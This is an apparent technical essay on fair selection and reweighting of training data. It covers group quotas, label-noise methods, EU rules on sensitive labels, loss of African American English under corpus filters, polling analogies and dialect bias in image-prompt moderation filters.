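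Let $n$ be the number of items and $\tau$ the share with correct labels, which the method needs to know or estimate. Let $S$ be the selection, $S_y$ its items with label $y$, and $S_{y,z}$ those that also come from group $z$. Roh and colleagues look for the items with the lowest losses subject to

$$|S| \le \tau n, \qquad |S_{y,z}| \le \lambda_{y,z}\,|S_y|$$

where $\lambda_{y,z}$ is the group's maximum share of the items with that label. They chose upper bounds because exact shares may be impossible. If each group must supply half of the items with a label and one group has none, no selection from that label can satisfy the rule.

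Upper bounds written this way don't solve the problem, though. The caps for each label add up to one, so if one group falls short, another must exceed its cap. The only selection they allow is still an empty one. The looser version that the algorithm uses does help. The researchers rewrite the task as a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items that fits within several limits. Rearranging their new constraint gives

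$$|S_{y,z}| \le \lambda_{y,z}\,|S_y| + (\tau n - |S|)$$

A group can now exceed its cap by as many items as there are empty places in the selection.

Finding the best selection is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. The algorithm therefore selects greedily, going through the items from lowest loss to highest and adding each one unless it would break a limit. During training, each combination of label and group gets a weight of $\lambda_{y,z}|S_y|/|S_{y,z}|$ to make up for any shortfall. After each epoch, the algorithm slightly raises the cap of the group with the higher loss, using a rule from the researchers' earlier system, FairBatch.

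Suppose the six scores from before are the items' values, all six items have the same label, and there are four places, with each group capped at half of them. The algorithm adds 0.9 and 0.8, rejects 0.7 and 0.6 because group A has reached its cap, then adds 0.5 and 0.4 from group B. If B had only the 0.5 item, the algorithm would stop at three items and leave the fourth place empty. A's two items would then get a weight of 0.75 each and B's one item a weight of 1.5, so that both groups have the same total weight.

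The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and trained logistic regressions on COMPAS and on a synthetic dataset. They measured unfairness with the equalised-odds gap, which is the largest difference, among people with the same true outcome, between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate.

| | Synthetic: accuracy | Synthetic: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
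| All the data | 66.5% | 0.557 | 50.3% | 0.123 |
| ITLM alone | 71.6% | 0.424 | 53.6% | 0.145 |
| ITLM with caps | 72.7% | 0.233 | 53.1% | 0.152 |
| ITLM with weights | 71.8% | 0.070 | 52.0% | 0.110 |
| ITLM with both | 72.7% | 0.064 | 52.1% | 0.044 |

ITLM alone widened the gap on COMPAS but narrowed it on the synthetic data, so cleaning labels doesn't always hurt fairness. On the synthetic data, the weights account for most of the improvement, and adding the caps helps little. On COMPAS, the caps alone didn't help, but combining them with the weights worked much better than using either alone.

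The COMPAS result is still weak evidence. The model answered a yes-or-no question correctly 52% of the time, and a model that ignores its input has no gap between groups. A more complicated method, FR-Train, reached 62.0% accuracy with a gap of 0.074, but it used a separate set of clean labels. When that set contained noisy labels, FR-Train's accuracy fell to 50.2%.

### Overlapping groups and impossible constraints

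Suppose a developer wants two documents, including at least one in a particular dialect and at least one about medicine. The four candidates score 0.9 (neither), 0.6 (dialect only), 0.5 (medicine only) and 0.4 (both). Taking the best document from each group gives a total score of 1.1. Taking the 0.4 document meets both minimums and leaves room for the 0.9 document, for a total of 1.3.

When many groups overlap, even checking whether any selection meets all the minimums can be NP-hard. Treating every combination of attributes as a separate group removes the overlap, but ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, many of which may have few items or none.

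Constraints can also be impossible to satisfy for simpler reasons. The minimums may add up to more than $k$, or a group may have fewer items than its minimum. M4, the method that balanced Google's image data, handles this by penalizing each violation.

Sivasubramanian, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *Training Data Subset Selection for Regression with Controlled Generalization Error*, use a similar idea but put the limit on each group's error instead of its number of items. Their method, SELCON, is for models that predict a number. It divides a validation set into groups $V_1, V_2, \dots$ and looks for a training subset and a model $h$ such that

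$$\frac{1}{|V_q|}\sum_{j\in V_q}\left(y_j - h(x_j)\right)^2 \le \delta + \xi_q \quad\text{for every group } q$$

The developer sets the acceptable error $\delta$, and $\xi_q$ is the amount by which group $q$'s error exceeds it. SELCON minimises the training loss plus $C$ times the total excess, so a very large $C$ makes the limits strict.

This approach suits a developer who wants the model to work well for a group but doesn't know how many examples that takes. Only the validation set needs group labels. The drawback is that a subset's value depends on the model trained on it, which also makes the problem NP-hard.

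### When the goal is diversity

Adding up scores can fill a selection with near-copies of one good item. In *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints*, Moumoulidou, McGregor and Meliou (2020) instead maximise the distance between the two most similar items, while taking an exact number from each group:

$$\max_{S}\ \min_{u,v\in S,\;u\ne v} d(u,v) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |S\cap g| = k_g \ \text{ for every group } g$$

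Maximising the sum of the distances would be easier to analyse, but it tends to choose items at the edges. In an example with 30 possible sites for bicycle stations in central Boston, it chose sites on the outskirts, while maximising the smallest distance covered the whole area.

A developer can no longer choose the best items from each group separately. Suppose group A has items at positions 0, 5 and 10 on a line, group B has items at 1 and 9, and the developer needs two from A and one from B. The most widely spaced pair from A is 0 and 10, but either item from B is then only 1 away from its nearest neighbour. Choosing 0 and 5 from A and 9 from B gives a smallest distance of 4. Without the group constraint, the developer would choose all three items from A, which gives a smallest distance of 5.

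The problem is NP-complete even with a single group. In that case a simple algorithm, which repeatedly adds the item farthest from everything already selected, always achieves at least half of the best possible smallest distance. No fast algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With several groups, the guarantees that Moumoulidou and colleagues prove are weaker:

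| Number of groups | Guaranteed share of the best distance, separate groups | The same, overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/14 | 1/29 |
| 10 | 1/29 | 1/755 |

These guarantees are for the worst case, and ordinary results may be much better. For a very small selection from a few groups that don't overlap, another algorithm guarantees at least a fifth of the best possible value.

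Size is a bigger obstacle for training data. The researchers assume that the selection is tiny compared with the pool. Their basic step takes time proportional to the size of the selection times the size of the pool, so choosing 100 million documents from a billion would take about 10<sup>17</sup> distance calculations.

### Quotas that hold on average

Tang and Yuan (2023), in *Beyond Submodularity*, require each quota to hold only on average. Their method assigns a probability $x_S$ to each possible selection $S$ and then draws one at random. With $f(S)$ as the value of a selection, $g_t(S)$ as the number of items it contains from group $t$, and $\alpha_t$ as the quota, the problem is

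$$\max_x\ \sum_S x_S\, f(S) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_S x_S\, g_t(S) \ge \alpha_t \ \text{ for every group } t, \qquad \sum_S x_S \le 1$$

In the example with six scores, the quota could now require an average of half an item from B. The developer would choose 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 half the time and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 the other half, for an average total of 2.3. A single fixed selection would have to include a whole item from B, which would lower the total to 2.2.

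There are far too many possible selections to list, so the algorithm adds a bonus to the value of every item from a given group. It finds the selection with the highest value, bonuses included, and adjusts the bonuses until the quotas hold. In the example, B's bonus is 0.2, which raises its best item from 0.5 to 0.7. That item then ties with A's third, and the developer can choose between them at random. The bonus has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for B by 0.2, so it is equivalent to a per-group threshold.

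Tang and Yuan's method guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible average value while meeting every quota, provided that adding an item never lowers a selection's value and helps less as the selection grows. Tang and Yuan also extend the method to handle maximums and limits on the difference between any two groups.

Quotas that hold only on average make sense if the developer draws a new subset for every epoch, as RCAP does, but they are risky if the developer draws once and trains on the result. With $m$ quotas, an optimal solution needs to randomize over at most $m+1$ selections, which can differ a lot. For example, choosing with equal probability between a selection with nothing from B and one with 40% from B meets a 20% quota on average.

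### Face images with biased labels

*Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) compares such methods when the labels are biased. The researchers trained models to predict gender from photographs of faces. They corrupted the training labels at different rates for different groups, at two strengths, 0.2 and 0.4. They defined the groups by race in two datasets, UTKFace and FairFace, and by heavy make-up in the third, LFW-A.

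Fair-BADS learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each training image instead of reserving places for groups. It estimates a range of plausible models and weights for each group, then pulls the groups' estimates towards a common centre. Its three versions (W, M and F) measure the distance to that centre differently. The method also uses a small set of images with unbiased labels.

The alternatives were ordinary training, FairBatch, FERM (which penalises unfairness during training), and two ways of weighting or selecting data that don't aim at fairness, BLO and BADS. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, then the gaps between groups in demographic parity (how often the model gives each group the same answer) and in equal opportunity (how often it correctly gives that answer). Both gaps are in percentage points, and lower is better. For the weaker label bias:

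| Label bias of 0.2 | UTKFace | LFW-A | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.8 / 6.2 / 8.8 | 88.4 / 14.2 / 4.1 | 71.6 / 17.0 / 19.8 |
| FairBatch | 80.3 / 8.2 / 12.3 | 88.9 / 13.1 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 13.9 / 16.8 |
| FERM | 84.3 / 6.9 / 9.5 | 86.0 / 14.2 / 3.5 | 69.9 / 41.6 / 15.6 |
| BLO | 80.5 / 9.9 / 15.4 | 88.8 / 14.7 / 6.8 | 68.0 / 12.8 / 16.2 |
| BADS | 81.6 / 6.8 / 14.1 | 88.4 / 14.0 / 5.6 | 66.1 / 15.9 / 20.3 |
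| Fair-BADS-W | 85.1 / 6.2 / 11.6 | 90.2 / 12.9 / 4.2 | 71.8 / 14.0 / 16.5 |
| Fair-BADS-M | 84.9 / 7.3 / 13.2 | 90.1 / 13.3 / 3.4 | 71.9 / 14.1 / 16.8 |
| Fair-BADS-F | 84.9 / 6.9 / 28.6 | 90.0 / 13.2 / 3.3 | 71.9 / 12.6 / 15.6 |

And for the stronger one:

| Label bias of 0.4 | UTKFace | LFW-A | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.0 / 25.2 / 29.1 | 82.1 / 27.3 / 19.2 | 65.6 / 39.2 / 40.2 |
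| FairBatch | 72.1 / 25.4 / 29.4 | 78.0 / 25.1 / 18.2 | 62.9 / 32.8 / 35.7 |
| FERM | 78.0 / 22.5 / 29.6 | 82.9 / 23.7 / 13.0 | 62.8 / 41.6 / 42.2 |
| BLO | 72.6 / 24.9 / 28.6 | 79.8 / 25.3 / 18.5 | 61.8 / 32.0 / 33.5 |
| BADS | 75.1 / 22.5 / 30.3 | 83.4 / 21.7 / 12.2 | 63.2 / 36.9 / 40.0 |
| Fair-BADS-W | 78.7 / 21.9 / 30.9 | 85.9 / 16.2 / 5.2 | 66.2 / 34.1 / 35.0 |
| Fair-BADS-M | 78.1 / 21.4 / 29.5 | 85.0 / 18.6 / 9.0 | 66.0 / 34.2 / 35.3 |
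| Fair-BADS-F | 78.6 / 21.1 / 28.6 | 85.9 / 18.9 / 7.9 | 66.3 / 32.7 / 33.5 |

On UTKFace with the weaker bias, all four existing methods were less accurate than ordinary training and had larger gaps on both measures, though only two of them, FairBatch and FERM, are meant to improve fairness. Results elsewhere were mixed. On FairFace, FairBatch made the usual trade-off, losing about three points of accuracy for a smaller gap. On UTKFace with the stronger bias, FERM did better than ordinary training on both accuracy and demographic parity.

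FairBatch may have performed poorly because it balances the groups' losses, and a loss measured against a biased label is biased too. A model can look equally accurate for both groups by repeating the mistakes in one group's labels.

Fair-BADS had the highest accuracy in every column, but it wasn't always the fairest. On UTKFace with the weaker bias, none of its three versions had a smaller demographic-parity gap than ordinary training, and all three had larger equal-opportunity gaps. Its clearest success was on LFW-A with the stronger bias, where version W cut the demographic-parity gap from 27.3 to 16.2 points and also raised accuracy.

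Some of its advantage over ordinary training may come from the clean labels. In another test on LFW-A, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with a CLIP model's predictions. With the stronger bias, version W still reached 84.7% accuracy, with a gap of 19.2 points. With the weaker bias, the best version, F, and FairBatch both reached 88.9% accuracy, with gaps of 13.3 and 13.1 points respectively.

Each average comes from only three runs, and two of the figures look suspicious because they are identical at both strengths of bias. FERM's demographic-parity gap on FairFace is 41.6 in both cases, and Fair-BADS-F's equal-opportunity gap on UTKFace is 28.6.

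### Pruning by effect on fairness

Another approach sets no limit for any group and asks how each training item affects the model's fairness. Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, start with a model trained on all the data, with a penalty for unfairness. They estimate how removing item $i$ would change the model's output for item $j$:

$$\text{influence of } i \text{ on } j \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{n}\,\Theta(x_i,x_j)\left[\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial f}\right]$$

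Here $\eta$ is the size of a training step, and $\Theta$ measures how much a training step on one item changes the output for the other. The first term in the brackets is the item's effect through the ordinary loss, and the second is its effect through the fairness penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$. Each item's fairness score is the sum of its effects through the fairness penalty over the whole training set. The method removes the items whose scores are closest to zero.

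Wang and colleagues tested this on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They first balanced the data by sex and income. When 20% to 40% of the data remained, the method was about as accurate as pruning by the ordinary loss and much fairer. Below 10%, unfairness was high again, and they suspect that so little data didn't contain enough information. Random pruning remained unfair and lost a lot of accuracy even though those models were trained with the same penalty, so the choice of items contributed something beyond the penalty.

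How much data can be safely discarded depends on the dataset. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise smiling, unfairness kept falling as the dataset shrank, but accuracy dropped sharply once less than 20% remained. On a set of online comments, models trained on less than 20% of the data after fairness pruning could no longer usefully predict toxicity. A model that has learned almost nothing can still have a small gap between groups, so a developer needs to check accuracy as well before deciding how much to discard.

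### Group labels and European law

All of these methods require group labels for at least some items. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include race, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex, age and language are not special categories, so a developer can count women and men without an exception, although the ordinary rules on personal data still apply.

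The EU AI Act's exception for correcting bias originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Parliament and Council extended it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

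The new Article 4a, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
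- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, with up-to-date security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

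A second paragraph extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, including a language model developer who wants to correct a filter. It doesn't require anyone to look for bias. The same six conditions apply, and the bias must also be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This may be hard to show for a training corpus, because changing a group's share of the data doesn't always change how a model treats that group.

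In January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported. Both paragraphs of the adopted article require strict necessity.

The conditions favor methods that need few or no labels. A developer might have to explain why something like OpenAI's weights for DALL·E 2, which needed no labels for gender, wouldn't work for race. The ban on access by other parties appears to rule out publishing sensitive labels with an open dataset, so outside researchers couldn't use them to check a correction. A developer who deletes the labels after correcting one filter has to label the data again to audit the next.

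Article 5 of the Act also matters for photographs. It prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as a face, to infer an individual's race or sexual orientation, but Osborne Clarke's text includes an exemption for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets.

Group labels may be inaccurate even when their use is allowed. A program that guesses a writer's dialect from the text, for example, can easily be wrong. If three in ten of the items labelled B really belong to A, a quota of 100 places for B gives B only about 70.

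## African American English in web text and safety filters

African American English is a variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans speak, as do some other people. It has its own grammar. For instance, speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "he running". Linguists also call it African American Language or African American Vernacular English. It is rare in web corpora, and filtering reduces its share further.

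### What C4's blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist, which was originally made to keep certain words out of a search engine's suggestions. The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, removing 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. Removed documents were on average about three times as long as those that stayed, and a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word.

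The researchers sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were mostly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Among documents containing the identity terms they checked, those with words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed.

To estimate dialect, they used a classifier trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data about race and ethnicity. It gives each document a probability for each of four categories, and they took the highest:

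| Most likely dialect | Removed by the blocklist | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

These figures imply that African American English made up about 0.11% of the documents before the blocklist. Giving the African American English documents that passed the blocklist a weight of about 1.6 would restore that share, but it would still be tiny. Most of the shortfall came earlier, from who publishes on the web and from C4's other filters. One of those filters dropped any document that a language identifier rated less than 99% likely to be English, and another dropped lines without final punctuation.

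Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web text. They pointed out that hateful writing often contains no listed word, and that a slur reclaimed by Black speakers is less offensive when they use it.

### Sixteen newer filters

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) ran the same classifier over 12 public corpora. African American English made up 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 and 0.03% in FineWeb. In FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that scores as educational, its share was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of that in FineWeb. The paper's counts for C4 imply that the blocklist removed 37% of the documents labelled African American English, close to the earlier 42%.

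They then tested 16 filters, including language identifiers, a toxicity classifier, quality classifiers with various reference sets, and large language models that rate a text's quality. The first test compared web pages from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be African American English with an equal number rated at least 80% likely to be White-aligned. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American English pages lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia in their reference sets.

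The study reports these gaps in standard deviations of each filter's score, not as retention rates. The same gap can lead a filter to remove very different numbers of pages, depending on the cut-off. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with means half a standard deviation apart. A cut-off that keeps 50% of the higher-scoring group keeps 31% of the other, a ratio of 1.6. A cut-off that keeps 10% of the higher-scoring group keeps 3.7% of the other, a ratio of 2.7.

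Page length may explain some of the gap. The African American English pages were about a third shorter, and Nait Saada and colleagues showed that length can affect the scores quality classifiers give.

The second test used three other sources of African American English: transcripts of recorded conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The test had no matching conversations or tweets in mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters penalise the dialect within each source. The results suggest that many filters would keep everyday African American speech more readily than lyrics, but few transcripts of such speech are online. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

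### What the surviving documents are like

Three native speakers of African American English, all with some training in linguistics, read 1,054 of the documents that the classifier had picked out of the two versions of C4. Of the documents in the filtered version that contained features of the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-generated. Others were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect, or forum posts exaggerating it.

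The annotators considered 28.9% of such documents inappropriate for a language model to produce and thought 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. They agreed so little on these two questions that the figures mostly reflect personal opinion. Both rates were higher without the blocklist, so the blocklist did remove some of the material it targeted.

Song lyrics are another source of distortion, because they differ from the way people talk to a chatbot. Nearly 15% of the documents labelled African American English shared a run of at least eight tokens with known hip hop lyrics before the blocklist was applied, and 12% did afterwards. If those percentages apply to the full counts, the blocklist removed about half of the documents with lyrics and 35% of the rest, so swearing in lyrics would explain only part of the loss.

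The blocklist also changed the grammar of the text that remained. Deas and colleagues used a program to count 17 grammatical features of the dialect. All 17 became rarer, some more than others. Leaving out "is" or "are" was the most common feature before the blocklist was applied and much less prominent afterward. Since speakers from different regions and social classes use these features to different degrees, the blocklist may have removed more of some speakers' writing than of others'.

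Giving the remaining African American English documents a weight of 1.6 restores their original count. It also multiplies the advertisements, lyrics and imitations among them by 1.6, and it does not undo the blocklist's effect on the grammar they contain.

### Skew inside a group

The running example can show the problem in numbers. Suppose B's 20,000 documents consist of 5,000 formal and 15,000 informal ones, and that 3,000 formal and 1,000 informal ones survive. B's share is still 9.1% after filtering, and a weight of 2.5 still restores it to 20%. But the weight multiplies formal and informal documents alike, so it cancels out of the informal share:

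$$\frac{2.5 \times 1{,}000}{2.5 \times 1{,}000 + 2.5 \times 3{,}000} = 25\%$$

Informal writing made up 75% of B in the pool. The correction restored B's share exactly, but the typical B document is now formal.

A quota filled by score does a little better. It reserves 8,800 places for B, which leaves 4,800 for documents that failed the filter. If the 2,000 remaining formal documents score higher than the remaining informal ones, the quota admits them first, then 2,800 informal ones.

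| | Formal B | Informal B | B's share of the data | Informal share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20% | 75% |
| Survivors | 3,000 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 25% |
| One weight of 2.5 | 7,500 (weighted) | 2,500 (weighted) | 20% | 25% |
| Quota filled by score | 5,000 | 3,800 | 20% | 43% |
| Separate weights | 2,500 (weighted) | 7,500 (weighted) | 20% | 75% |

The last row uses two weights, 0.83 for formal documents and 7.5 for informal ones. These weights get both shares right, but they require a label for style as well as for group, and they lower the effective sample size from 38,500 to 25,400. The 4,000 B documents alone have an effective sample size of only about 1,700.

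Even then, the 1,000 informal documents that passed the filter have to represent 15,000, most of which it rejected. If the filter is a blocklist, none of the 1,000 contains a listed word. In the C4 documents that passed, the annotators found words with asterisks in place of letters, and misspellings that weren't on the list. Giving informal documents more weight makes these altered spellings more frequent, but it can't add examples of how people use the listed words themselves.

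### The same flaw in opinion polls

Pollsters faced this problem long before anyone filtered web pages. In quota sampling, each interviewer has to interview a set number of people in each category, such as women under 35, but chooses which people. In probability sampling, a random procedure picks each person, and the interviewer has to keep trying to reach them.

In *A Comparison of Full-Probability and Probability-with-Quotas Sampling Techniques*, Stephenson (1978) compared the two methods directly using the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. The survey interviewed about 1,500 people a year in 1975 and 1976, half of them chosen by each method. In the quota half, interviewers walked around an assigned block from a fixed starting point and interviewed eligible people they found at home. They had quotas for sex and age, and also for employment among women.

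The quotas produced the right balance on the characteristics they covered. Women made up 52–53% of the quota samples and about 58% of the probability samples, where men had apparently refused more often. But only 52% of the men in the quota samples worked full-time, compared with 66% in the probability samples, because the interviewers had found too many men who were at home during the day. Among women, whose employment did have a quota, the two methods gave the same result.

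A developer who fills B's quota with whatever passed the filter will over-represent B's formal documents. Interviewers introduce the same kind of bias when they fill a quota of men with whoever answers the door, because they over-represent men who are often at home.

The experiment also shows that the damage can be limited. Apart from a handful of variables related to work, sex and household size, Stephenson found about as many differences between the halves as chance would produce. Quotas had an advantage in large cities, where interviewers for the probability samples often had to accept refusals, while quota interviewers could go next door. How much a quota distorts the results depends on whether what makes people (or documents) easy to get is related to what one wants to know.

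Before the 1948 US presidential election, Crossley, Gallup and Roper all used quota samples and predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman by 5 to 15 points. Truman won by 5, according to *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls*. The quotas covered area, sex, age, race and economic status, and the same account attributes the error to interviewers' freedom to choose respondents within them. Another problem was that the pollsters stopped polling two weeks before the vote, according to CBS News. American pollsters then moved to probability methods, but many in Britain still used quotas in 1992, when they wrongly predicted a Labour victory.

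Weights have failed in the same way. British polls missed the Conservative victory of 2015 because their samples contained too many Labour supporters. Research Live's *Unrepresentative samples led to GE polling miss, inquiry concludes* reports that an official inquiry found statistical adjustment had done little to fix this. Weighting can correct the share of young men in a sample, but if the young men who answer polls vote differently from those who don't, it gives more influence to unrepresentative respondents.

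The pollsters' remedy was to select people at random within each category. For a corpus, that means drawing B's 8,800 documents at random from all 20,000 in the pool, which would give about 6,600 informal ones, or 75%. It also means ignoring the filter for B and accepting rejected documents with whatever flaws they have.

### Who fills the quota

All of this assumes that the developer knows which documents belong to B. For African American English, the answer comes from the tweet-based classifier, and the three annotators' readings show how far to trust it:

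| Classifier's probability of African American English | Documents in C4 | Contain features of it, according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong more often when it was more confident. Many of its mistakes were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, which resemble African American English in vocabulary but contain none of its grammar. Another mistake was a document in Hawaiian Creole.

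Raising the cut-off, the usual way to deal with doubtful labels, makes matters worse here. About 45 of every 100 places filled from the top row of the table would go to documents with features of the dialect, compared with about 23 of every 100 filled from the bottom row. Across the whole table the figure is 42%. If roughly half of those documents are by native speakers, only about a fifth of the quota would go to text by the people it is meant for. The table covers only a fifth of the C4 documents that got the label. In the rest, African American English was the most likely of the four categories but had a probability below 50%, and the annotators didn't check any of those documents.

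Errors in the other direction, where the classifier misses African American English, are harder to count. It will probably label a long page in mostly mainstream English with a few features of the dialect "White-aligned", which excludes the page from the quota. The quota is filled instead with text that best matches the classifier's model of the dialect, which favors lyrics and caricature over ordinary writing.

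The same errors weaken the audits. The test of 16 filters on web pages used a cut-off of 80%, and in C4 only 30% of the documents above that cut-off contained features of the dialect. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, part of the gap comes from filters correctly giving low scores to keyword lists. The blocklist's 42% removal rate likewise applies to documents labelled as African American English, and the rate for documents actually written in it could be higher or lower.

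Deas and colleagues recommend that developers involve speakers of African American English in choosing sources. A corpus of recorded conversations comes with labels based on who was speaking, which quotas and weights cannot supply. They also warn that collecting more text without consent would threaten speakers' privacy, and they cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English. So the aim may be a model that understands the dialect without necessarily imitating it.

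### Image prompts in six varieties of English

Weights and quotas leave the filter unchanged. A developer can also correct the filter itself to change which documents pass. In the running example, if the filter kept half of B's formal documents and half of its informal ones, 2,500 formal and 7,500 informal documents would pass. B would then need no correction if A's rate stayed at 50%.

The best recent evidence on how to do this comes from filters that screen the prompts people give to image generators. They judge requests and not training data, but they are the same kind of text classifier. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested three of them with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts. Each prompt appeared in standard American English and in five other varieties, which the researchers produced by having GPT-5.4 rewrite the original. The first number in each cell is the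 percentage of harmful prompts that the filter caught, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged:

| | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6 / 15.6 | 37.3 / 3.8 | 30.0 / 0.2 |
| African American | 88.1 / 32.4 | 52.4 / 8.1 | 26.9 / 0.1 |
| Chicano | 76.1 / 43.8 | 45.2 / 2.8 | 28.2 / 0.2 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 74.1 / 21.3 | 41.9 / 8.6 | 28.5 / 0.3 |
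| Indian | 69.4 / 15.7 | 34.6 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 0.2 |
| Jamaican | 73.2 / 8.0 | 41.7 / 6.5 | 25.4 / 0.2 |

Kim and colleagues call this the dialect penalty. The open-source filter NSFW-T was twice as likely to block a harmless prompt in African American English as the same prompt in standard English, and almost three times as likely to block one in Chicano English. OpenAI's filter instead missed more harmful prompts in both varieties than in standard English. The penalty isn't universal, since Indian English made little difference to NSFW-T and Jamaican English halved its false alarms. Kim and colleagues also count LatentGuard's higher catch rate as over-flagging, but a filter is supposed to catch harmful prompts. The evidence of over-flagging is its false-alarm rate, which doubled for African American English.

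A separate cut-off for each dialect would fix some of this. In African American English, NSFW-T flagged more of both harmful and harmless prompts, as it would with a lower cut-off. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, raising the cut-off until false alarms fell back to 15.6% would still let it catch about 73% of harmful prompts, slightly more than in standard English. With the same adjustment for Chicano English, it would catch only about 44%, because its scores largely fail to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in that dialect, a problem that requires a better filter. Separate cut-offs also require the system to recognise a prompt's dialect from a sentence or two.

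Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the penalty. The researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until their similarity to the originals, as measured by CLIP, matched that of the dialect versions. The typos matched to African American English raised NSFW-T's false alarm rate by 0.03 percentage points, compared with 16.8 for the dialect itself.

The bigger doubt is whether these prompts are in the dialects at all. When another model translated them back into standard English, an automated judge found the same content in 98.5% of pairs, but no native speaker checked the wording. Two of the published examples, one in African American English and one in Chicano English, add "and stuff" to a harmless description, and both score above 0.9 for toxicity. A filter that penalises GPT-5.4's version of a dialect might penalise real speakers' writing less, or more. Kim and colleagues do not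 claim that their prompts represent any community.

### Retraining the filter on balanced data

To find the cause, Kim and colleagues retrained the small language model behind NSFW-T on nine-tenths of their prompts and tested it on the rest, keeping all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split. Every training set was as large as the one with only standard English, which works out at about 4,150 prompts. They compared four methods:

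- Ordinary training minimises the average loss, whatever the mix of varieties.
- Balanced data gives each of the six varieties a sixth of the training set.
- Balanced batches keep an unbalanced training set but draw equally often from 12 groups, one for each combination of variety and label (harmful or harmless).
- Worst-group optimisation, with a method called GroupDRO, uses the same balanced batches and also changes the objective.

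GroupDRO tries to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. It gives each group a weight $q_g$, which starts at 1/12, and after each training step updates it according to the group's loss $\ell_g$:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{0.01\,\ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{0.01\,\ell_h}}$$

If one group had a loss of 2 and the others had a loss of 0.1 for 100 steps, that group's weight would rise from 8% to about 38%. When all the losses are close to zero, the weights barely move, so GroupDRO becomes the same as balanced batches.

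The table shows averages over ten training runs. The last two columns give the average difference between a dialect and standard English, in percentage points:

| Training data | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in harmful prompts caught | Gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | Ordinary | 95.0% | 68.2% | 0.00 | 11.47 |
| 99.5% standard | Ordinary | 97.7% | 84.6% | 0.02 | 5.24 |
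| 99.5% standard | Balanced batches | 98.7% | 90.8% | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 99.5% standard | GroupDRO | 98.7% | 91.5% | 0.00 | 2.93 |
| 99% standard | Ordinary | 99.95% | 99.5% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 99% standard | Balanced batches | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 99% standard | GroupDRO | 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| A sixth from each variety | Ordinary | 100% | 99.95% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

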